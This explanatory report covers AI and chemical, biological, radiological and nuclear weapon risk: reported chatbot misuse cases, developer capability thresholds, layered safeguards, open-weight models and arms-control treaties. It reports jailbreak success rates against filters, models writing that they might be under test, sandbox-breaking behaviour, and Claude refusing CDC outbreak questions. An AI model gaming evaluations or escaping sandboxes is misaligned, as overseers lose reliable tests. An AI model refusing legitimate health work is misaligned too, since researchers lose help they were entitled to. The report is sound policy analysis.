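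The developers built the classifier from the NNSA's list of signs that a conversation might be dangerous. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that they tested it on more than 300 artificial prompts because real conversations would have raised privacy concerns. The NNSA then checked whether the classifier had judged the prompts correctly. This let the government contribute its knowledge of nuclear risks without Anthropic having to share its customers' conversations.

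The classifier was 96 per cent accurate in preliminary testing, according to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*. The company had already begun using it on conversations with Claude. Anthropic's own assessment, in a longer account of the project called *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, is that early data suggests the classifier also works well on real conversations.

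A test with 300 prompts is too small to show how the classifier will behave across millions of conversations, nearly all of them harmless. If half of the prompts were harmless, a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 200 would have a 47 per cent chance of flagging none of them. Over a million harmless conversations, the same classifier would raise about 5,000 false alarms. If another 100 conversations were dangerous, only about one alarm in fifty would be genuine. Students, reactor engineers and hospital physicists would trigger many of the false alarms, so what happens after an alarm matters as much as the classifier's accuracy. Having a person review a flagged conversation harms an innocent user much less than closing the account does.

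Artificial prompts may also be easier to classify than real ones, because someone who wants weapons secrets has good reason to disguise the request as ordinary research and may spread it over several conversations.

The classifier detects suspicious questions but does not measure how much Claude's answers would help the person asking. Measuring that would require a trial like Amazon's with a scenario about weapons design, and the results might be too sensitive to publish.

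Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar filters with the NNSA. The filters would work for models that run on the companies' own servers, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the filter out. The main protection against a nuclear attack is then keeping uranium and plutonium under guard, as it was before AI.

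## Has AI already been used in real attempts?

People planning violence have already asked chatbots for help, and at least two of them set off bombs in the United States in 2025. Nobody has publicly tied AI to a mass-casualty attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Most of the other known cases are accusations or unfinished investigations, and it is usually hard to tell whether the AI made any difference. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that federal investigators posing as ordinary users obtained the GAO's attack plans, so those plans do not count as real attempts.

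### Two bombings in 2025

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a vehicle outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before explosive material inside it went off. Seven other people had minor injuries. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives in the days before. The sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called it the first case he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build such a device. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT's answers contained only information that was already public, along with warnings against harmful or illegal acts.

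Both statements can be true, because McMahill was describing how Livelsberger prepared, while OpenAI was arguing that he could have found the same facts elsewhere. A soldier with long training probably could have, though the chatbot may have saved him time. The chatbot did not make his attack very effective, since he was the only person who died.

On 17 May 2025 a car bomb exploded outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing the bomber, Guy Edward Bartkus, and injuring four other people. The FBI said he had used an AI chat program to look up information about explosives. Federal prosecutors also accused a second man of supplying him with material and experimenting with him beforehand. That man died in custody in June 2025, so no court tested the accusation. If it was true, Bartkus had a human partner and some practice as well as a chatbot, and nobody has shown which of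 these mattered most.

### Poison plots and other criminal cases

The best-known alleged plot involving AI and a toxin comes from India. In 2025 police investigated a doctor and several other people, alleging that they had used chatbots and AI search tools to learn how to produce ricin. The allegations remain unproven, and according to Digi24, it is unclear whether the AI's answers contributed anything. People plotted with ricin long before chatbots existed, so this case alone does not show that AI has made such an attack easier.

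In June 2026 Brazilian police arrested a 36-year-old man after OpenAI alerted the FBI to his conversations with ChatGPT. According to Daily Pakistan's *Man arrested for Planning Son's Murder using ChatGPT*, investigators allege that he discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking schools, churches and police officers, and that he looked for information about poisons, including ricin. He denies intending to harm his son, and his lawyer says the conversations were not serious. Prosecutors had not charged him when a court released him in August with electronic monitoring because the investigation had taken too long.

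OpenAI gave the Brazilian police the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. The messages may help show what he wanted, but without the replies nobody can judge whether ChatGPT refused, gave him useful information or encouraged him.

Two cases from November 2026 are at a similarly early or uncertain stage. A man in Charlotte is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave his estranged wife step-by-step instructions for poisoning him, according to KNST AM 790's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026). The alleged target was one person, and a lawsuit presents only the plaintiff's side. In the other, Talker News' *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (2026) reports that a court heard AI had encouraged a "doomsday prepper" who made an explosive device, and that police evacuated 80 properties when they raided his flat. Encouragement could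 lead to more attempts even if a chatbot teaches nothing new, but a defendant has an obvious reason to blame a chatbot.

### The questions people asked ChatGPT

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, says the newspaper's sources included researchers who study biological weapons and current and former employees of AI companies. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons.

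Some of the users got detailed answers. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that employees thought even high-school biology students could have followed some of the instructions. One user received a detailed answer about ricin and then said they wanted to kill their parents, according to Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026). OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell the police.

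OpenAI replied that it trains its models to refuse requests for instructions or planning that could hurt people, and that it contacts the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. The Brazilian case shows that the company sometimes makes such reports. However, it must judge which users are serious, and one who asks about a poison and then talks of killing relatives seems like a strong candidate for a report.

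The Journal also described a dispute inside OpenAI. The company had internally classed GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, but OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals could block health researchers. That concern is reasonable, since Digi.no reports that when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was tracing a virus outbreak on a cruise ship, Anthropic's Claude hampered the work by refusing questions that contained the word "pathogen".

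Hundreds of people are a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI counted about 800 million a week in October 2025, so 800 people would be one in a million. The true number is probably higher, because OpenAI can count only the questions it notices, and a careful person would not mention a weapon. Some of the people it noticed may have been students, novelists or people testing the chatbot's limits. The Journal could not tell whether the questions were real attempts or tests, according to the Romanian article *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*. Users put similar questions to Claude, Gemini and Grok. Employees said that requests about mass-casualty attacks were increasing, but more users or better detection could produce the same trend.

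None of the accounts of the Journal's report describes a user who went on to make a weapon. The report is good evidence that safeguards failed and that some people were interested, but it cannot show how much the answers helped.

### Anthropic's five biological cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a more sophisticated group of users, working scientists who used Claude for research that, in the company's view, could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic did not claim that any of them intended harm, and it withheld the names of their countries and institutions.

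| Research | What Claude supplied | How the safeguards performed |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a mosquito-borne virus | Editing of later research documents | A filter blocked the original grant application |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Help with planning studies, analysing data and writing | Filters confined the work to older, weaker models |
| Immune evasion in relatives of the smallpox virus | A complete draft grant application in about an hour | Filters allowed it, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
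| Animal venoms | Help building a catalogue and software to design new molecules | Filters mostly allowed it |
| Toxins and a virus protein | Computer redesign work and progress reports | Filters mostly allowed it |

Anthropic's clearest estimate of uplift is for the bird flu project, where it judged that Claude had provided limited, mostly clerical help over several weeks and thousands of messages. The scientist already had an affiliation with a credible institution and apparently the means to do laboratory work. Across all its cases, Anthropic says the help ranged from organising documents to real acceleration of research. It concludes that the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat.

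Anthropic was suspicious partly because the users hid who and where they were. But Claude is not offered in the countries where they worked, so anyone there would have had to hide their location to use it, even for cancer research. One researcher asked Claude to keep progress reports vague about which toxins and proteins the work involved, which could suggest a weapons project, though a scientist might also do this to protect unpublished results. The work on the mosquito-borne virus was a stronger warning sign, because the application presented it as civilian although it was due to take place at a military research institute.

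Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity connected with institutions of states it considers adversaries and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Scientists on the mosquito-borne virus project reached Claude through a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers. Anthropic closed the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. The platform later used another company's more permissive model for questions that Claude would refuse. One developer's refusals therefore offer little protection if a comparable model will answer.

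News coverage made the cases sound more certain than they were. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* refers to "potential plots", although it also quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, calling the situation "incredibly nuanced". CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports Anthropic as saying that its cases are evidence of the models' capability but cannot show that anyone would use that capability for weapons. Anthropic had written this about laboratory evaluations, and presented the cases as a different kind of evidence.

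In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, the biosecurity specialist David Stiefel writes that there is "clear evidence" that some people will try to misuse AI. Anthropic's section on conventional weapons supports this better than the five biological cases, which don't establish it because nobody knows what the scientists intended. The section describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Its members already had expertise and hardware, and used Claude in place of software engineers.

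### Why legitimate laboratories do the same experiments

The scientists' intentions are hard to judge because the same work can have a defensive purpose. Bird flu rarely spreads between people, and health officials want to know which changes might let it do so, so they can recognise a dangerous strain early. Researchers may test such changes in animals.

In 2011, publicly funded teams at recognised laboratories in the Netherlands and the United States reported making bird flu viruses that spread through the air between ferrets. American government advisers first asked journals to leave out details, then accepted revised papers, which the journals published in 2012. Biologists still disagree about whether such experiments are worth the risk that a laboratory accident could release the virus or a published result could help someone else make it.

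Vaccine research raises a similar problem. To help design a vaccine, scientists may remove a gene that helps a virus escape the immune system and see whether the virus becomes weaker. If it does, they have also shown that the gene matters, which could help somebody who wanted to preserve or strengthen its effect. Several states pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, but doctors now use tiny amounts of it to treat migraines and muscle spasms.

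Asking scientists about their work may not reveal the purpose of the whole programme, because they may not know it themselves. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet organisation that secretly developed biological weapons. It employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

### How much does the absence of an attack prove?

Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic intelligence service, MI5, has warned that AI could make it easier for terrorists to obtain biological weapons, or could even generate unknown pathogens, according to Digi24. The warning is not evidence of an actual plot. MI5 may know of plots it cannot discuss, so McCallum may have better reasons for concern than the public record provides, but outsiders cannot check them.

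That record includes no mass-casualty CBRN attack with AI help, but such attacks were already so rare that a few years without one prove little. About 2 per cent of the CBRN plots that Gupta and colleagues counted caused 100 or more casualties. At that rate, 40 plots in the four years since ChatGPT appeared would lead to fewer than one such attack on average. Forty is probably a high estimate, since START has recorded no more than ten events in any year since 2017.

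- At a 2 per cent success rate, the chance of seeing no mass-casualty attack is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 per cent.
- If AI had doubled the success rate to 4 per cent, the chance would be 0.96⁴⁰, or about 20 per cent.
- If AI had raised it to 20 per cent, the chance would be about 1 in 7,500.

The quiet years are therefore strong evidence that AI has not already made most plots succeed, but only weak evidence that it has not doubled their success rate. They are also little evidence of what AI could do for plotters who have not yet used it.

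The record so far is almost no help in judging whether AI has raised the risk of a pandemic. Righetti estimated that the yearly chance of a small group causing a large epidemic could rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent if AI greatly helped novices. The chance of four years without such an epidemic would be 99.4 per cent at the lower rate and 96.1 per cent at the higher, so people could not tell which rate was right after only a few years, even though the higher is nearly seven times the lower.

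AI may also have been used in plots that nobody has connected with it. Police usually see chatbot conversations only if they seize a device or a company hands the conversations over. If a suspect runs a model on their own computer, no company has a record of what was said. Governments may also keep a foiled plot secret to protect their sources or because a trial is pending.

Companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons. It also says it picked its most notable cases, so they don't show how common misuse is or what a typical case looks like. A company has some reason to publicise misuse it caught, because that makes its safeguards look effective, and less reason to describe misuse it missed. The Wall Street Journal learned about the ChatGPT users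 partly from current and former employees, rather than from a report OpenAI had chosen to publish.

The count of known cases can also exaggerate AI's role. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots for everyday questions, so police will find them on many suspects' phones, along with search engines and maps. The number of such cases will rise as more people use chatbots, even if they give attackers no advantage. To judge whether AI helped, investigators would need the complete conversation, the suspect's other research and some idea of what the suspect could already do. They have not published all three for any of the cases here.

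## How do AI developers decide that a model is dangerous, and what protections follow?

The largest AI companies decide whether a model is dangerous by testing it against their capability thresholds. Anthropic calls this approach an "if-then" commitment. If a model could help someone create a dangerous weapon, for example, the company should add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model.

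A model that reaches a threshold can still be released. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release one once the required safeguards were in place. Testers therefore try to find out what a model could do without its safeguards, which may be much more than the public version will do.

### Where the companies draw the line

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In its reports on individual models, Anthropic calls them CB-1, for known kinds of weapon, and CB-2, for novel ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two similar levels, High and Critical, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has one level for CBRN threats. Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each.

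| Threshold | Whose ability counts | Weapons covered | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 (July 2026) | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help them make or obtain a weapon that could do catastrophic damage, and use it |
| Anthropic, CB-2 (July 2026) | A well-funded team | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Replace a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit |
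| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Novices with basic relevant training | Known chemical and biological threats | Give meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | Experts, or the model working by itself | Mainly novel threats | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do the whole job without people |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 (September 2025) | People with low to medium resources | All four CBRN classes | Give help that adds to expected harm on a severe scale |

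OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold, and during development if a model reaches "Critical". Google DeepMind reviews the case for a model's safety before release. It also sets a lower "alert threshold" so that it knows when a model is getting close to a dangerous level of capability.

In Anthropic's footnotes on CB-2, the team might have millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from leading universities. Perhaps a few hundred people in the world have the expertise it lacks, and the weapon could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

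Some people fall between Anthropic's two thresholds. For example, a trained microbiologist working alone on a known microbe has more than basic training but is not making anything novel. This gap affects when the company has to act more than it affects the protections themselves, because a filter that blocks a novice's question will usually block the same question from a microbiologist.

Anthropic's 2025 thresholds covered all four CBRN classes, but its current ones leave out radiological and nuclear weapons, as OpenAI's do. Amazon's trial of 527 people found material uplift only for radiological devices, so the same finding at Anthropic or OpenAI would not cross either company's current thresholds. Radiological devices would probably kill fewer people, which is a sensible reason to give them less attention but a weaker reason to set no threshold at all, given that the one large trial to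 compare the four classes found material uplift only for them.

Companies also have to choose what to compare a model with. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, and Anthropic suggests for CB-2 a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date keeps small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed. Suppose, for illustration, that each new model makes a novice 20 per cent more likely to succeed than the previous model did. No single release would look alarming beside its predecessor, but after ten releases the novice would be about 6.2 times as likely to succeed (1.2¹⁰). A past baseline is hard to recreate, however, because researchers can block chatbots in a trial but can't remove everything that chatbots have added to the web since 2021.

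The definitions use terms such as "significantly help" rather than numbers, so each company chooses its own tests and pass mark. Gupta and colleagues note that developers differ substantially in how they do this. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. In 2024 it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance because they might miss new risks or prove too cautious. This flexibility is reasonable when models change so fast, but it makes it hard for an outsider to show that the company has broken its own rule.

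### Verdicts on recent models

Anthropic first applied its stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Developers usually publish a report called a system card with each new model. According to a summary of the *System card* for Opus 4, Anthropic ran trials in which people tried to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, had experts probe the model, and asked it questions about laboratory work. Anthropic could not rule out from the results that the model gave dangerous help, so it applied the stricter protections.

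In June 2026, Anthropic reached a milder verdict on Claude Sonnet 5. It judged that the model would give limited help to people who otherwise could not develop such a weapon, but it was uncertain how much the model might speed up people who already had the expertise. In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, also places the model at CB-1 but not CB-2. This judgement rests on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already placed below CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that the company considered disqualifying for CB-2. In expert testing, Mythos 5.1 had fallen short on strategic judgement, original ideas and giving technical advice with the right degree of confidence. Specialists are valuable partly because they know which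 ideas to abandon, so a model that lacks this judgement is a poor substitute for one.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was acting as a precaution. It has since treated other leading models the same way.

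Google DeepMind reported in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its alert threshold for CBRN. Three months later, it placed Gemini 3 Pro below the full threshold. The company found that Gemini 3 Pro sometimes gave information an attacker could use, but that its instructions were generally not complete or detailed enough to be of significant help.

These verdicts are a poor way to rank the companies' models. The same model could reach High at OpenAI and stay below Google DeepMind's threshold because the two companies ask different questions about it.

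### Acting without proof

Anthropic and OpenAI gave Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent stronger protections without having shown that either was dangerous. They reasoned that leaving a dangerous model unprotected, which may contribute to many deaths, is a worse mistake than restricting a harmless one, which annoys customers and means spending money on filters.

Let p be the chance that a model really is dangerous, L the expected loss that protections would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the protections. Protecting the model is worthwhile when

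p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L.

If the loss from an attack would be 1,000 times the cost of preventing it, a company should act whenever the chance of an attack is above 0.1 per cent, long before it has proof that its model is dangerous.

Anthropic changed its policy in October 2024 so that it had to show that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. An inconclusive test therefore meant more protection.

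Precaution makes the labels less informative, though. Once a company treats all its best models as having crossed a threshold, the label no longer distinguishes a model that only just raised doubts from one that greatly helps an attacker. Attention then moves to the next threshold, where Anthropic has reasoned differently. It treated Opus 4 as having crossed the earlier threshold because nobody could rule that out, but it placed Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 below the next one, CB-2, because testers saw particular weaknesses in them.

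Anthropic has promised in its policy to protect against a wider range of uses at CB-2, and it already applies what it calls expanded biological safeguards to Opus 5.5.

### Who checks the companies?

Most of the checking is internal. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and its chief executive and a designated employee make the final decision on whether the protections are adequate. Anthropic must commission an outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. Reaching CB-1 or CB-2 does not by itself require one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in governing the company, can ask for a review at any time.

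Anthropic bars these reviewers from having a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to anyone who works there, and it aims to choose people who would lose little by criticising it. It admits that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review.

Outside reviewers who examined the published evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that it probably fell short of CB-2. They had reservations about the method because the verdict depended heavily on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts, and Anthropic had not disclosed any independent check of it.

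A company that tests its own model can also miss some of what the model can do. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step before answering. The company thought this probably had not hidden much. But such a mistake can only make a model look safer than it is, and the company has a commercial interest in its models looking safe.

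*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than other recent Claude models to write that they might be undergoing a test. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its tests a less certain guide to how the two models will behave in ordinary use. It was discussing unsafe behaviour in general, but a test of weapons knowledge would also mislead if a model answered differently when it detected signs of a test.

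Published reports often leave out what an outsider would need to check a developer's conclusion about whether a model is dangerous. STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, lists what developers should disclose, but Gupta and colleagues report that its creators found no model report that met all the criteria. The amount of detail also varies between companies. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called OpenAI's report on that model "stingy" after reading two of Anthropic's. Some secrecy is justified, because a full account of a test could show an attacker which questions to ask. Independent reviewers could read the unpublished parts, but only if the company lets them.

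Companies can also change their promises. Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next safety level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI policy research institute. The rewrite of 24 February 2026 separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow those recommendations if its rivals do not.

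Anthropic justifies this as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. The argument has some force for biological weapons, because an attacker can choose the capable model with the weakest safeguards. This reasoning also makes the promise weakest when competition is most intense, which may be when developers are most tempted to cut corners.

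The new policy commits Anthropic to delaying a model if the company has a clear lead and cannot argue strongly that the risk is contained, or if its rivals have strong protections that it has yet to match. But both commitments apply only to models that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research, so a model that reached only CB-2 would not trigger them.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safety and security measures first. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The delay is evidence that a company will sometimes slow its own work for safety when no binding rule requires it, although Anthropic was free to decide otherwise.

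### Layers of protection

No single safeguard stops every misuse, so developers combine several, hoping that each will catch what the others miss. This works best when the safeguards fail on different requests. If three safeguards each stopped 90 per cent of dangerous requests and failed independently, only one dangerous request in 1,000 would get past all of them. But a disguised request that gets past one may get past the others too, and if all three missed exactly the same requests, one in ten would get through.

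The innermost layer of protection is training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Developers give it examples of requests it should refuse and similar ones it should answer. Anthropic reported in late 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 responded harmlessly to 99.78 per cent of clearly prohibited requests, failing on about 1 in 450. It also refused 0.23 per cent of legitimate requests on sensitive subjects, up from 0.05 per cent for Sonnet 4.5, and chemical weapons were among the subjects with the most such refusals. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 in longer conversations about biological weapons but slightly worse on single requests, mostly those about illegal drugs.

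Tests of this kind mostly measure how a model responds to people who ask directly. Persistent users get more from a model, as the GAO's investigators did from all four chatbots they tested.

Filters, or classifiers, check a conversation as it happens. Anthropic designed its filters to check the user's question and then the answer while the model is still writing it, so that they can cut off a reply partway through. In early 2025 it published test results for the first version, called Constitutional Classifiers. Of 10,000 computer-generated prompts designed to get past the model's safeguards, 86 per cent succeeded without the filters and 4.4 per cent succeeded with them. The filters raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing power needed by about 24 per cent.

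Automated attempts are probably weaker than those of a skilled person. Anthropic also invited the public to try to defeat a version of the filters, and four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels of the challenge. An attacker who could not get through alone might copy someone who did. Anthropic's policy therefore includes payments to people who report weaknesses, and the company plans to retrain the filters as new weaknesses appear.

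Stricter filters also block more legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. In November, Help Net Security reported a further fall of about 40 per cent between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. If Fable 5.1 blocked biology questions as often as Fable 5 did after the August change, then Fable 5.2 blocks about nine of every 100 questions that the original filters would have blocked.

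Anthropic says the filters in Fable 5.2 are as robust as the previous ones, which would mean it reduced false alarms without letting more dangerous questions through. A better classifier can do that, but the published percentages can't confirm it because they count blocks, not the dangerous requests that got through. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, so people with everyday questions probably gained the most.

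When Fable 5.2 blocks a biology question, Opus 5 responds instead. A student with a harmless question still gets help, while someone with a dangerous one has to get past a second model's safeguards. This is less frustrating than a refusal, but a scientist may not get the best available answer.

Monitoring takes place after the conversation, when there is more time. Anthropic planned to have a small, cheap model scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a more capable one. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that since June 2026 Claude has also assessed its own conversations just after replying. On Fable 5, these assessments caught 78 per cent of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. The reported false-positive rate was 1 per cent.

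These figures cover all kinds of harm, and the 78 per cent is a share of the harmful conversations that another program detected. If that program detected 90 per cent of all harmful conversations, and the self-assessments found none that it had missed, the self-assessments would catch about 70 per cent of the total. The system flags conversations without blocking them, so it can help the company close an account or make a report, but only after the user has read the answer.

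The Nuclear Threat Initiative finds it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted every case of possible misuse described in its September 2026 report. However, a company can report only the cases it finds, and one group of users returned within days.

Some developers also relax the safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes these as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is open only to approved users, and organisations can apply through a programme for the life sciences. In 2024, Anthropic planned to judge applicants on how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their work was. Vetting may keep out strangers with bad intentions, but it would probably have approved Bruce Ivins, the army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters.

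Developers can also remove dangerous material from the data before training begins. In 2025 researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute filtered out texts about biological threats and trained models on the rest. This greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, with little effect on their performance on other tasks. The effect lasted through substantial further training on the missing material, though the models could still use dangerous information supplied by a user. The models were small, and a more capable one might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology, which no developer could remove without making the model useless to doctors.

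Protections that run on a company's servers work only if no one steals the model's parameters, since a thief could run a copy without any filters. Anthropic's 2024 security plans required several people to approve access to the parameters and included fake copies that would raise an alarm if an intruder touched them. According to Mathur, the company has since set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

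The 2025 version of the ASL-3 security standard did not cover sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger at that level came from many people using a model without safeguards, and that a widely shared method of defeating the filters was more likely than theft to cause this. Theft matters more at CB-2, where the concern is a single well-funded team.

Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect CB-2 models with security roughly equal to Level 4 on a RAND scale, which should withstand most operations by the most capable state hackers. Under its own plan, the company would extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and share policy recommendations with governments, but it does not commit to Level 4.

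### Why open-weight models weaken most of the layers

A developer that publishes a model's parameters gives up most of these controls.

| Layer | Model on the developer's servers | Model that anyone can download |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | Stops most plain requests | Others can train the refusals away |
| Filters | The developer runs and updates them | Each user decides whether to run them |
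| Account monitoring | The developer can investigate and close accounts | The developer sees nothing |
| Vetted access | Approved users get more help | Everyone has the same access |
| Filtered training data | Limits what the model knows | Still works, though others may add the missing data |
| Security of the parameters | Makes theft harder | Nothing is left to steal |

Anthropic's argument about insiders helps explain why publishing a capable model's parameters matters. At the first threshold, Anthropic feared that many people would have such a model without safeguards, and publishing the parameters creates that situation directly.

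Some recent estimates put the best open-weight models about four months behind the leading closed models. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and Amodei, according to Mathur, puts Chinese models six to 12 months behind American ones. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out dangerous biological help from Opus 4. With a lag of four to 12 months, open-weight models of similar general ability would have appeared between September 2025 and May 2026.

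That calculation is rough, because two models with the same general ability may know different amounts about biology. But it fits the open-weight GLM-5.2's high score on the virology test. If Opus 4 did need its filters, some models that people can now run without filters probably need them too.

Developers of open-weight models can still act before publication. When OpenAI prepared its gpt-oss models in 2025, it trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology, to imitate what a hostile user might do. It concluded that this version did not reach OpenAI's High capability threshold and added little to what other open-weight models could already do. This is a better test than checking whether the original model refuses, because it measures the version an attacker would use. However, comparing each release with other open-weight models lets the baseline drift gradually, which a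 fixed date is supposed to prevent.

Publishing a model's parameters lets hospitals run it without sending patients' data to a company, and lets safety researchers examine its inner workings. A virologist whose questions Fable blocks can use an open-weight model without asking anyone's permission. These benefits are a good reason to publish most models, but the reason weakens as a model's biological ability grows, because nobody can recall the copies if the developer misjudged that ability.

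If open-weight models keep catching up, safeguards on closed models will mostly just delay misuse. Even a few months could let DNA suppliers improve their screening or health agencies get better at detecting outbreaks, but only if the developer tells them early what its tests have found. Anthropic's plan for CB-2 includes sharing the most worrying routes to a weapon with policymakers so that they can prepare. This would still be useful after someone else had published an equally capable model.

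## What do treaties and laws require?

Governments have controlled CBRN weapons and many of their ingredients for decades. Those controls hinder attackers equally, whether their advice comes from a textbook, a closed model or an open-weight model without filters. Laws for AI developers are much newer. Most require companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but let the companies decide how much risk is acceptable.

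### The weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, and nearly 190 states have joined. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire microbes or toxins of a type or in a quantity that has no peaceful justification. They also may not make equipment for delivering microbes or toxins as weapons.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Its members spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001 and the talks collapsed. The Soviet Union joined the convention at the start but still ran a vast secret weapons programme through Biopreparat. Inspectors might have struggled to catch it, because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and a laboratory can regrow a destroyed stock from a tiny sample.

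The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans its members from developing, making, keeping or using chemical weapons. The OPCW's inspectors visit military sites and ordinary chemical plants, and by July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. Inspection works less well against a government that lies or that uses a common industrial chemical. Syria joined in 2013, and in January 2023 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that its air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018.

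The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allows the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to keep nuclear weapons for now, but they must not help others to get them and must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors check that these members do not divert uranium or plutonium from power stations and research reactors. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

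These inspections mainly detect cheating by governments. A separate convention on physical protection, which members strengthened in 2005, makes each state responsible for protecting nuclear material from theft.

### Resolution 1540 and private groups

The UN Security Council addressed the threat from private groups in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member. Each state must outlaw the making, acquisition, possession, transport and use of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by anyone acting without a state's lawful authority. It must also track and guard related materials and control their export.

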